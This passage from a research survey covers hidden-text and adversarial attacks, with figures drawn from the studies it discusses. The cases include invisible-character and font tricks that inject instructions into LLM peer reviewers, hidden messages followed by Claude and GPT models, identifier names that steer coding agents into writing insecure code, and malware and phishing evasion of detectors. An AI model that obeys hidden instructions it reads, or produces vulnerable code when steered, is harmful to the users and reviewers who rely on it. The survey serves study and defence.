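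Removing these characters can damage legitimate text. Scripts of India and some emoji use zero-width joiners, so Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, advises filtering only the patterns that can carry hidden messages rather than deleting every zero-width character. Direction commands help display Arabic or Hebrew next to English. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would protect an English filter but corrupt Russian text. A translation service therefore has to leave more of these characters in place than a company that serves one language.

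### Code that reviewers misread

In *Bad Characters*, a person reads the text correctly and the model gets it wrong. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) uses the same difference between stored and displayed text to mislead the person instead. Its programs mislead someone reviewing them on a screen, while the compiler processes them exactly as stored. These programs are not adversarial examples, because no machine-learning model makes an error.

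Most compilers accept any character inside comments and quoted text. Boucher and Anderson put text-direction commands there, which made code look like part of a comment or a comment look like code. In one example, a function appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100 because a return statement that looks like part of a comment ends the function early. They built working examples in 12 programming languages.

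Boucher and Anderson gave software suppliers 99 days to respond before making the problem public in 2021. Of the 19 organisations they contacted, nine committed to releasing a fix. Eleven offered rewards for reports of security problems, and five of these paid an average of about $2,250. Boucher and Anderson found that recipients tended to dismiss a report immediately if it did not fit a familiar type of vulnerability.

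Software suppliers disagreed about who should deal with the problem. The code hosts GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code began to make direction commands visible. The Rust compiler now rejects code that contains them, and the GCC compilers give a warning. The developers of the LLVM compilers put the check in a separate tool to avoid slowing compilation. The Java team said that editors should handle the problem. Boucher and Anderson thought that compilers should, because a check there protects people whatever editor they use.

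Boucher and Anderson proposed that compilers reject only direction commands left open at the end of a comment or quotation, since only these can rearrange the code outside it. GitHub searched more than a billion recent changes to public code for this pattern and found 7,444 matches, fewer than one in 130,000. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, often caused by tools that insert direction commands incorrectly. The rest included code that someone had deliberately made hard to read, and two cases in which people who had received the confidential warning were trying out the technique in public.

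Criminals have since hidden code with other invisible characters. In October 2025, the security company Koi Security discovered GlassWorm, a campaign that spread malicious extensions for Visual Studio Code. Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains* reports that the extensions had been downloaded more than 35,000 times and that the hidden code did not show up in editors. The fixes made after *Trojan Source* had evidently not covered these characters. Scientific American reported a larger wave in March 2026, when security companies found GlassWorm in hundreds of code repositories and extensions. It also reached two packages that together had roughly 135,000 downloads a month.

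AI coding tools often ask a person for permission before running a command, which gives attackers another opportunity. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that characters that control text direction could lead someone to approve a different command from the one shown on the screen.

### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

Documents such as PDFs can hide text without unusual characters. An author can print a sentence in white on a white page, or in tiny type, and software that extracts the text will still read it. In July 2025, journalists at *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding text in manuscripts to influence reviewers who rely on language models. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Most of the hidden sentences were instructions to review the paper favourably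 or recommend acceptance, and three papers contained a full outline for a very positive review.

At least one author planned to withdraw a paper. Others said they had set a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this, because a trap could have used a harmless or absurd instruction, whereas all of these instructions favoured the author. The 18 papers are probably an undercount, since an author could hide text in the version for reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

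It is less clear that the original instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of them, and the model mentioned weaknesses despite the request not to. Its review was positive, but so was the one it wrote without the hidden text. In Lin's tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the person explicitly asked the model for criticism.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with 898 conference papers and 12 models. It used a custom font that displays different letters from those stored in the file. A person might see an ordinary copyright notice where the model receives an instruction to write only a positive review. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to ratings typical of accepted ones, although the effect varied sharply between model families.

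A filter for unusual characters would not detect this, because the stored letters are all ordinary. Comparing the extracted text with the OCR output for the page would detect it. Lin recommends this comparison for journals, and *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a system that flags any manuscript with a mismatch for a person to inspect. The system also deletes white text and zero-width characters automatically.

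Screening tools that look for harmful content can miss hidden instructions. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested several on 17 of the papers Lin found. A general moderation tool detected none of the instructions, and a language model acting as judge detected 64.7%. A method called EmbSearch detected all of them with no false alarms. However, these instructions were already public and many were copies of one another, so new ones may be harder to find.

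### Messages in invisible characters

Invisible characters can also spell out a message. Graves tested whether models would follow such messages, using 30 trivia questions. Each question contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, written in one of two invisible codes. A model failed the test if it gave only the hidden answer. In three quarters of the conditions, Graves also told the model that the hidden text was there, often with an explanation of how to decode it. The table combines all conditions:

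| Model | Followed the hidden message, no tools | Followed it when able to run code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A model that can run code can write a short program to decode the message, which explains most of the difference. The high figures also depend on the hints. Without hints or tools, no model followed more than 1.1% of the messages, and with tools alone, the models followed between 0 and 11%. The figures with hints show what the models could decode, but an attacker who controls only a web page or a document cannot normally give the model such hints, so the figures without hints are a better guide to the risk from such an attacker.

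The two invisible codes also worked on different models. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages in one code and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of the messages in that second code. A test with a single code could therefore make a vulnerable model look safe. The experiment covers only two companies' models and predates models released later in 2026.

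### Is this the missing scenario?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system that an attacker would have to fool with an indistinguishable change. *Bad Characters* suggests some candidates. A government could use hidden changes to conceal incitement to violence from social media moderators who depend on machine translation. A company could use them to keep stock analysts' search tools from finding bad news in its financial filings. In both cases, people have to be able to read the text, and obvious tampering might attract attention.

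Invisible changes may be the easiest option for both attackers, but neither needs the altered text to match an original. Analysts have no clean copy of the filing for comparison, so the filing only has to look normal. The company also writes the filing and could choose duller wording that the search tools would miss. People who spread hatred can often use visible misspellings instead.

The same applies to manuscripts. The reviewer has never seen the paper without its hidden text, so the page only has to be plausible. Plausibility is also the constraint for GlassWorm, whose displayed code has to look harmless to a programmer. Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average.

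ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a group that had agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers checked whether these reviewers complied. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

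The check identified 795 reviews by 506 people in that group, and a person verified each one. The organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. In tests before the submission deadline, most models had followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

The organisers had to work with other people's papers, and the authors could compare any altered version with their own copies. A visible sentence in the middle of a paper would have brought complaints from authors and warned reviewers. These constraints come close to the rule set for which Gilmer and colleagues had no example.

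There are two objections to counting this case. First, the people who altered the papers were enforcing a rule, whereas Gilmer and colleagues were looking for a threat to a system. Second, the change did not have to stay secret, because the method was public for almost the entire review period and still caught reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues say it was easy to circumvent and may have caught only the most careless ones. The first objection matters less for the choice of constraint, since an attacker who wanted to alter other people's papers would face the same requirement. The second is more serious because it suggests the text had to be out of sight but not impossible to find.

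Even if the ICML case counts, it does not support a norm bound. White text on a white page changes no pixels, whether it is one word or a thousand, so limiting the amount of hidden text would not affect whether a reader could see it.

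## Source code, which both compilers and people read

A compiler turns source code into instructions for a computer and requires the code to follow the language's rules exactly. Programmers read the same code to check, repair and extend it, and they rely on things the compiler ignores, such as whether the names make sense. Researchers who altered film reviews had to ask people whether the meaning had survived. With a program, running the original and altered versions on the same inputs answers much of that question, but it doesn't show how the code reads to a programmer.

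Suppose a function adds up a customer's invoices and stores the result in a variable called "total". Someone could rename the variable "sum", "x" or "average", and the function would still return the same number. To a reader, "sum" is as clear as "total", "x" is no help, and "average" is misleading. A programmer who believes the name "average" may multiply the result by the number of invoices to get the total, not realizing that the result is already the total.

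Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, distinguish a program's operational semantics (what the computer does) from its natural semantics (what people understand when they read it). They argue that an adversarial example should preserve both. Their practical reason is that people review code before a project accepts it. They cite a study by Tao and colleagues in which reviewers at Eclipse and Mozilla rejected 21.7% of patches because of bad names or broken conventions.

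### Edits that leave behaviour alone

Several kinds of edit change how a program looks but not what it computes:

| Edit | What it preserves | What an automatic tool may notice | What a reviewer may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a local variable | Every operation and its order | A clash with an existing name, or a break with the project's spelling rules | A name that does not fit the variable's job |
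| Adding unused code | The result | An unused variable, or code that obviously never runs | Lines with no purpose |
| Restructuring, such as replacing one kind of loop with another | The result, if the logic carries over exactly | Usually nothing, because both forms are legal | A departure from the project's habits |
| Replacing a data type or library function | The result on ordinary inputs | Some mismatched types and risky functions | An inconsistent or old-fashioned choice |

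Renaming is the safest of these, but other parts of a program may refer to a function or data field by its name. Yang and colleagues therefore renamed only local variables, which exist inside a single piece of code, and chose names that the code did not already contain.

Compilers and style checkers can often report a variable that nothing uses, and a system could delete it before passing the code to the model. Yefet and colleagues point out that this does not work for all unused code. A block may run only if a long calculation gives a particular answer, and no tool can determine for every such block whether it will run.

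Restructuring code can accidentally change what it does. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, list four kinds of restructuring: exchanging types of loop, rearranging branches, rewriting arithmetic in a longer or shorter form, and replacing a constant with a variable that holds it. Rearranging branches can go wrong in a program that subtracts 50 from a balance above 100 and otherwise adds 10, which turns 120 into 70. If someone splits the rule into two tests, one for balances above 100 and then one for balances of 100 or less, 120 first becomes 70 and then 80. The rearrangement preserves the program's behavior only if the first branch cannot affect the second test.

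Replacing a data type can cause subtler differences. In one of their edits to C++ programs, Quiring and colleagues replaced a text object that grows as needed with a fixed-size array. They acknowledge that the two are not strictly equivalent. The altered program gives the same answers until someone enters text that does not fit in the array.

### One visible change

Programmers routinely use tools that list every line changed between two versions of a file. Such a comparison would reveal all of these edits except tricks with invisible or look-alike characters. Yefet and colleagues accepted in 2019 that "every change is perceptible in code" and limited the number of changes instead. Their attack could rename one variable or add one unused variable, but not both.

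Renaming one variable in the sorting function described earlier made code2vec predict the name "contains" with 99.97% probability. Adding one unused variable made it predict "escape" with a probability that rounded to 100%. Across the study's three models, attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer succeeded up to 89% of the time, and attacks aimed at any wrong answer succeeded up to 94% of the time. The attacks used the models' gradients, so the attacker needed access to the model or a good imitation of it.

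Allowing only one change keeps the two versions of the code similar, but the new version may still look odd. In one of the study's examples, the new name is a meaningless string of seven letters. Anyone reading the function that contains it would wonder what it meant, but the model makes its mistake in a different function, and someone who checked only that one would see nothing wrong. Yefet and colleagues suggest that renaming some variables would go unnoticed because the names matter little to readers, but they evaluated only the models' predictions.

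One tested defence finds the variable name that fits worst with the other names in the code and hides it from the model. Human reviewers similarly notice names that look out of place. Hiding every variable name makes renaming attacks impossible, but it also removes information the model could use.

### Imitating another programmer's style

Quiring and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring the altered code to remain readable and plausible. They therefore ruled out junk code and syntax that a normal developer would not use. They also did not change the layout, because any formatting tool can change it.

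Their targets were two authorship classifiers. The data came from a 2017 Google programming contest in which 204 people each solved the same eight problems in C++. Training on seven problems and testing on the eighth made the classifiers learn each person's habits rather than the solution to one problem. The better classifier identified the right author 90% of the time and the other 88%.

The attacker could submit programs and see the classifier's scores, but knew nothing about how it worked. A search procedure tried sequences of 36 possible edits, such as replacing one type of loop with another or using a different function to print results, and kept those that moved the scores in the direction the attacker wanted. The attacker could check that the programs still worked by running them on the contest's own test inputs.

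| Aim | Success against the first classifier | Success against the second |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the real author | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Imitate a chosen author, with two samples of their code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Imitate a chosen author, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |

To hide an author, the attack usually added, removed or changed fewer than five lines in programs that averaged 74. Against the first classifier, those few lines usually altered about half the features. A programmer comparing the files would consider the edit minor, even though the change in features was enormous.

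The study also surveyed 15 people, who found the altered code plausible and hard to tell from unmodified code. This comes closer to testing plausibility than asking whether a highlighted change looks acceptable. However, contestants write in a hurry, so an odd habit may stand out less in their programs than in a carefully maintained project.

Plausibility also matters more for some of these aims than for others. A malware author who wants to blame another programmer needs the code to look as if that person wrote it, but a programmer who only wants to publish anonymously may not care if people can tell the style is disguised.

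### Asking programmers about the new names

Yang and colleagues tried to build naturalness into the attack. Their method, ALERT, uses a language model to suggest names that fit the surrounding code and keeps those closest in meaning to the original. In one example, a function checks whether a "buffer" is empty, and ALERT renames the buffer "queue". An earlier method, MHM, picks names without regard to meaning and gives the buffer the long name of an unrelated command handler.

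Four programmers compared 100 short pieces of C code with their altered versions, in which the new names were highlighted. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT's names averaged about 3.95. The paper gives the average for MHM's names as 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another.

Tian and colleagues repeated this design for their method, CODA, which combines restructuring with renaming. Four other programmers rated 450 pairs. CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.5, while CARROT, which renames variables and inserts unused code without regard to naturalness, averaged 2.94. The raters judged finished examples, so the scores do not separate the effect of restructuring from that of renaming and cannot confirm Tian and colleagues' statement that their restructuring does not affect naturalness.

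All the raters in both studies preferred the methods that took naturalness into account, which makes the ranking fairly convincing. The scores are less informative, since ALERT's rose by half a point when different people rated different examples. The question also combines two requirements, because "queue" might look natural where "buffer" was the right word. The raters saw the original beside a highlighted change, so they were not judging whether the altered code would pass as genuine on its own. The two studies had eight raters in total, compared with the 378 people who judged altered text for Dyrmishi and colleagues.

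Natural names also make an attack harder. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, ran ALERT and MHM against the same models. These are the results for CodeBERT, a language model trained on code:

| Task | ALERT | MHM |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising functions that do the same thing | 11.1% | 36.6% |
| Finding security weaknesses | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| Summarising code in words | 39.4% | 90.6% |

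The two methods also search differently, so the choice of names may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap resembles the change in TextFooler's results when Morris and colleagues tightened its limits on synonyms.

A model's accuracy on unaltered code also affects how often an attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues reported that ALERT succeeded 53.6% of the time against CodeBERT when the task was detecting security weaknesses. On their dataset, CodeBERT answered only 64% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on unaltered code. On the dataset that Mu and colleagues used, it was right 99% of the time, and ALERT's success rate fell to 1.7%. A model that is close to guessing is easy to fool, so a high success rate may be due more to the model's weakness than to the quality of the attack.

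### GPT-4 as the judge

Mu and colleagues doubted that ALERT's names were as natural as the earlier ratings suggested. They gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4 the original and altered code and told it that the altered version was adversarial. The model rated each new name from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. ALERT averaged 1.94 and MHM 1.16.

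Six programmers then rated some of the same examples. For those from ALERT, GPT-4 gave the same score as the programmers 49% of the time and came within one point 90% of the time. The paper's agreement figures do not include the programmers' average score, but they limit how high it could be. Even if every disagreement favoured ALERT, with 41% of the human scores one point higher than GPT-4's and the other 10% four points higher, the human average would be only about 2.75, assuming the rated examples were typical. The six programmers therefore seem to have judged ALERT much more harshly than the eight in the earlier studies did.

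The code came from different datasets, and the questions differed. The instructions also told GPT-4 that the code was adversarial, which may have biased it towards finding fault. A score of 4 or 2 means little without knowing what question was asked.

The agreement between GPT-4 and people is also weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-4 gave most of ALERT's examples a 1 or a 2. If people's scores were similarly low, a judge that always answered 2 would also be within one point of nearly all of theirs. For MHM, exact agreement was 86%, but GPT-4 gave the great majority of those examples the lowest score, so its scores varied too little to test agreement well.

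Correlation is a stronger basis for comparison because a judge cannot raise it by repeating one answer. Mu and colleagues trained a smaller model on GPT-4's ratings, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings. The best of seven existing measures, which included edit distance and a comparison of embeddings, reached about 0.44. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a language model finds the code, had almost no relation to people's ratings.

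The smaller model was less reliable at deciding whether a particular piece of code was genuine. It rated 1,000 unaltered examples from each of three datasets and gave between 4% and 9% of them a score of 2 or less, as it did most adversarial examples. More than 60% of the genuine code scored 4 or less. Real programmers also choose clumsy names, so requiring good names will exclude a lot of genuine code.

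A language model can therefore help to rank attacks or discard the worst names before people see them, but it cannot yet replace people in judging whether altered code would pass review. The model used as a judge may also share the weaknesses of the model under attack, as with the sentence encoder that accepted reversed meanings in Morris's experiment. Newer models may judge better, but someone would still have to compare their judgments with those of programmers, preferably a group of more than six.

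### Names that influence coding agents

Most of the models in these experiments are old and small and do narrow tasks, such as predicting a function's name. Programmers now use coding agents, which use a language model to read a project's files, write new code and test it. The files often include code that strangers have published. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *NameTrap* whether the names in such code could make an agent's own work less secure.

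Researchers removed some of the code from Python files in popular open-source projects and asked agents to fill it in. Some files had names chosen to encourage a particular security weakness. These files contained no instructions to the agent and no insecure statements, and they differed from the unaltered versions only in those names.

As a control, an agent first completed each file ten times with its original names, and the file stayed in the study only if the weakness never appeared. Other control versions had random or neutral names. All six agents in the main comparison used the same language model, so differences between them came from the software around the model.

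| Names in the file | Insecure results, average of six agents | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.6% | 1.3% and 13.1% |
| Random | 11.8% | 5.6% and 20.0% |
| Purposefully chosen | 31.1% | 23.4% and 56.0% |

One agent, Aider, raises the last average considerably. Without it, purposeful names led to insecure code 26.1% of the time, still more than twice the rate for random names.

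Chang and colleagues report a rate of 0% for the original names because they selected only files that passed ten attempts without producing the weakness. A file that produces it in one attempt out of ten still has about a 35% chance of passing all ten, so some of the insecure results with neutral names might have occurred without any renaming. The controls with new names give a fairer baseline than the 0% rate.

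The comparison with the controls may not be entirely fair either. A file with purposeful names entered the test only if an agent had already produced the weakness in a trial run. Chang and colleagues describe no such trial for the random and neutral names. Choosing files that had already worked once could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Across 30 combinations of ten language models and three of the agents, the rate ranged from 5% to 75%. Adding a sentence that told the agent to avoid security weaknesses lowered the average only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and the rate rose in half of the combinations.

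Seven code security tools correctly reported none of the intended weaknesses in the renamed files, because the weaknesses did not exist until an agent wrote them. Chang and colleagues recommend checking the agent's output instead. Two of the seven tools detected the weaknesses there, but the study used those same two tools to decide what counted as insecure, so it cannot show how many weaknesses they missed.

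The checks confirmed that only names had changed and that the code still worked, but nobody tested whether programmers would find the new names plausible enough to accept.

### How misleading names affect people

An agent has to work out what the missing code should do, and names are some of the best evidence it has. A person might draw the same conclusion from them. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) compared people and models on the simpler task of predicting a short function's exact output for a given input.

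The human results came from an earlier study of 50 computer science students by Nguyen and colleagues. It used 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, in Python and JavaScript. Some versions had meaningless names and others had names that suggested the wrong purpose. Le and colleagues gave the same functions to seven small language models. They tried 21 kinds of prompt. Averaged over all of these, five of the models got fewer than a quarter of the answers right whatever the names, so the table shows only the averages for the best two:

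| Who answered | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Experts | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Removing the original names barely changed the two models' accuracy, but false names lowered it by 11 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that the models could process the code without the original names but were still affected by false ones. For the better model, most of the drop was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python it fell only from 70% to 65%.

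The students as a group lost much less, but beginners and intermediate programmers did worse with misleading names. Experts appeared to do better with them, and Le and colleagues think this is because experts rely more on a program's structure than on its names. But the "experts" were experienced students, and they gave about 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

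The models in this experiment have at most 8 billion parameters and are far less capable than the best models of 2026. Predicting the output of a short function is also very different from adding code to a large project. The study does show that false names can harm both people and models, and can do more harm than meaningless names.

### An adversarial example, or just bad code?

On the broad definition, someone who chooses a name to make a model err has created an adversarial example, even if the name also misleads people and the model has done nothing unusual in failing on bad code. It is harder to decide whether the model's answer is an error at all, which depends on what makes an answer correct.

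When the task is to predict a program's output, the correct answer is what the program outputs when run, even if every programmer would predict something else. In authorship attribution, the correct answer is whoever wrote the code, even if it imitates another person's style so well that experts might all name that person. The usual test of label preservation relies on people's judgments of the altered object, so it could give the wrong answer in both tasks. A successful forgery would fail the test because people would attribute it to the wrong author.

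Other tasks depend on how people read the code. If someone asks a model whether a function is easy to understand, renaming "total" to "average" changes the correct answer, so a model that lowers its rating has not made a mistake.

Completing someone else's code falls between these cases. A good programmer follows a project's conventions, including its names, so an agent that ignored names would often write the wrong code. But a completion that introduces a security weakness is not what the user wanted, and it is harmful whether or not a person would have made the same mistake.

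The choice of defence depends partly on whether the misleading names also mislead people. If they do, clearer names will help both people and the model, and a reviewer has good reason to reject the bad ones. Defenders can also rename variables as freely as attackers can. Mu and colleagues trained a model to replace suspicious names with more natural ones, which restored the correct answer for 87% to 99% of adversarial examples, depending on the task and the model under attack. But if the names mislead only models, they may look fine to a reviewer, and a tool that replaces unnatural names would have nothing to correct.

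The experiment with coding agents had no human participants, so it does not show whether the agents were more easily misled than people. Testing this would require programmers to complete the same files with the same purposeful, random and neutral names.

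## Programs, documents and web pages that must still work

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals who spread it need a program that runs, locks the files and gets past the virus scanner, but the program doesn't have to resemble any earlier version. So the rules Gilmer and colleagues set out for malware require only that it work.

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, notes that attackers do not always keep their changes minimal, though researchers commonly assume they do. A ransomware family may switch from encrypting files directly to encrypting them from inside another running program. The victim suffers the same damage, but the two versions execute so differently that a step-by-step comparison of their behaviour would find them not equivalent. The attacker needs to preserve the program's purpose, which is a looser requirement than preserving its semantics.

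Published attacks usually start from an existing malicious program and require the altered version to do the same things, which researchers can check. The altered program has to work, and it should contain no telltale traces that a simple tool could find without machine learning. It also has to be plausible if a human analyst inspects it, as happens with some samples that a detector cannot classify.

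### Small changes with obvious traces

A small change to a program's features can be easy to detect. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of an attack on Android apps by Grosse and colleagues. The attack changed at most 20 features and edited only the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The apps still worked, but they now declared permissions they never used, which a simple check can find and remove.

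Rosenberg and colleagues attacked a Windows malware detector by adding system function calls that have no effect. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could filter out such calls, and that the way the attack patched the program is a known sign of malware.

Disguising the whole program causes a similar problem. Antivirus companies often classify a program as malicious because it hides its code, even if the disguise doesn't affect what the program does. An attacker may therefore do better with many additions that belong together than with a few that serve no purpose, even though the few would be a smaller change under a norm that counts or adds up the feature changes, such as L0 or L1.

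### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to avoid these faults and tested it with about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Roughly a tenth counted as malicious because at least four of the antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged them. The researchers trained the classifiers on two thirds of the apps and tested them on the rest.

The standard classifier, DREBIN, lists an app's contents, such as permissions and web addresses, without running the app, and adds up a weight for each item. A hardened version spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more items. The attacker in the experiment knew everything about both classifiers and altered only malicious apps that the classifier had detected. In one setting, the attack stopped as soon as the classifier classified the app as harmless. In the other, it continued until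 the score was well within the normal range for harmless apps.

| Classifier and setting | Malicious apps detected before the attack, of 5,952 | Altered apps generated without tool errors | Misclassified, of those generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, just past the boundary | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| Standard, well past it | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Hardened, just past the boundary | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
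| Hardened, well past it | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes every app on which the program-analysis software failed. Counting those apps as failed attacks lowers the rate to the percentage in the third column. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, not to a theoretical limit on the attack. That is reasonable, since a patient attacker could fix the bugs. But the software failed more often when the attack had to make more changes, so the excluded apps may not be typical, and nobody knows how the classifiers would have labelled them.

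The hardened classifier also missed 31% of the unaltered malicious apps, compared with 10% for the standard one. Some of this gap came from the researchers' approximate reconstruction of the hardened version.

Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that someone could offer malware alteration as a service.

They argued that the altered apps were plausible because, apart from a small amount of artificial code, the attack added only complete pieces of genuine apps. They also compared several overall statistics of the altered apps with those of harmless ones. The vast majority fell within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps, although a range that wide excludes only extreme cases. Evading the hardened classifier took more feature changes but hardly affected these statistics.

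The researchers argued similarly that the apps still worked, because the attack only added code and was designed to keep the additions from affecting what the app did. To check this, they installed each altered app on an emulator, software that imitates a phone, and started it. They call this a smoke test, which reveals serious damage but does not explore everything the app can do. For example, an app that steals passwords only when the user opens a banking app would start normally on the emulator even if the alteration had broken the theft.

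The experiment shows that two classifiers that examine an app's contents can misclassify thousands of altered apps that still start. It does not show how many of those apps could still do harm, or whether a detector that monitors apps as they run would have flagged them. No analyst looked at the altered apps, so it is also unknown whether an expert would have found them odd.

### Does the altered program still work?

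Pierazzi and colleagues also recorded how earlier attacks on software had supported the same two claims:

| Target | Evidence that the function survived | Evidence of plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Windows programs (Kolosnjaji and colleagues) | By construction, since the original code is untouched | None |
| Windows programs (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Monitoring software confirmed the same sequence of original calls and results | The added calls cause no errors |
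| Web page scripts (Fass and colleagues) | By construction | By construction, except where a script uses obsolete components |
| Android apps (Yang and colleagues) | Installed and ran each app | By construction |
| PDF files (Xu and colleagues) | Observed the malicious network activity in an isolated test environment | A reader program can open the file |

The PDF test is the most direct because it checks for the harmful behaviour itself. If the altered file still makes the same network connections as the original, it has kept the function that mattered to the researchers. The test does not check how the page looks to a person. Appearance may not matter to an attacker whose file does its damage on opening, but it would matter to one who wants the victim to keep reading or expects an analyst to look.

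Xu and colleagues' attack also showed that the presence of fonts in a file strongly influenced the classifier's decision, although fonts have little to do with whether a PDF is dangerous. Such a feature is easy for an attacker to change and equally easy for a defender to drop, so evading a classifier that relies on it may be weak evidence that a better detector could be evaded.

Even a method designed to keep apps working has to be tested, as the apps altered by Yang and colleagues show. Their method, like that of Pierazzi and colleagues, was meant to produce realistic code that kept the app's malicious function. But Pierazzi and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues' method broke most of the apps, with failures appearing after ten or more modifications on average. Evading the hardened Android classifier takes more than 50 changed features on average, so most apps would probably have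 stopped working before they evaded it. A study that checked only the classifier's output would have counted broken apps as successful attacks.

Malware does not come with test inputs, unlike the contest programs that Quiring and colleagues altered. To check that altered malware still works, researchers have to run it in isolation and decide which of its actions count as its function. This takes time, and some researchers skip it. Rullo generated thousands of altered Windows programs to train a detector, using methods designed to preserve function, but did not run them. Rullo considered the check unnecessary for training a detector but essential for anyone who wants to use the programs in an attack.

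### When no working variant gets through

A feature-space attack can succeed even if no real program has the required features. Rullo argues for a stronger possibility, that some malicious programs have no working variant of any kind that evades a given detector. Let $\mathcal{V}(m)$ be all the variants of a malicious program *m* that keep its function, and let the detector *D* give 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". The successful variants are then

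$$\mathcal{E}(m, D) = \{\, m' \in \mathcal{V}(m) : D(m') = 0 \,\}$$

This set may be empty. It would be empty for a detector that called every file malicious, though such a detector would be useless. Even when the set has members, an attacker who tries variants one at a time may need arbitrarily many attempts to find one, so no preset limit is enough for every program, detector and search method.

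This argument is about what is possible, and Rullo gives no example of a program for which the set is empty. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a type of detector that comes close to this case, the monotonic classifier. Adding a feature can only raise its malicious score, so an attacker who can add parts to a program but not remove any will never succeed. Incer and colleagues built one for Windows malware, but it raised many false alarms and its detection rate was 13% lower on average. An attacker who can make other edits might still evade it, for example by starting with a harmless program and adding a small malicious part.

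Rullo also applied 11 published techniques to 285 malicious Windows programs, five from each of 57 families, to try to evade MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The least successful technique found a variant that evaded MalConv for 1% of the programs, and the most successful found one for 96.5%. Together, the 11 techniques found one for 98.3%, which is all but about five programs.

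A failed search does not prove that no evasive variant exists, because each technique stopped after 15 or 80 rounds and could make only certain kinds of edit. Some of the variants that evaded the detector might not work, so the true number of successes could be lower. The variation between techniques is the more useful finding, because anyone who had tested MalConv with only the least successful technique would have concluded that it was almost impossible to evade.

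$\mathcal{V}(m)$ contains only variants that keep the program's function, but attackers can also change the function, as in Rullo's own example of ransomware that changes how it encrypts files. Even if no variant of one program evades detection, a new program with the same purpose might.

### What people notice on phishing pages

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then deceive a person. Most technical papers study only the first step, as Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* They compare their approach with a study by Lee and colleagues, who tested perceptibility by asking people how similar an altered logo was to the original. Someone who arrives at a phishing page sees only that page and has to decide whether it is genuine, so Yuan and colleagues tested plausibility instead.

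The researchers recruited 470 people in the United States and showed each person screenshots of 15 web pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands. Seven pages were legitimate and eight were phishing. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four phishing pages that the researchers had altered, each in a different way, to evade their own detector, and four real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's detector in 2022. Participants rated each page from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate" and could explain their answer.

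| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing | Analysed comments that named the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | |
| Typing errors added | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Small images added at the bottom | 50–56% | 8 of 61 |
| Password visible as the user types it | 50–56% | 11 of 137 |
| Background image added | 50–56% | 3 of 89 |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% | Not known |

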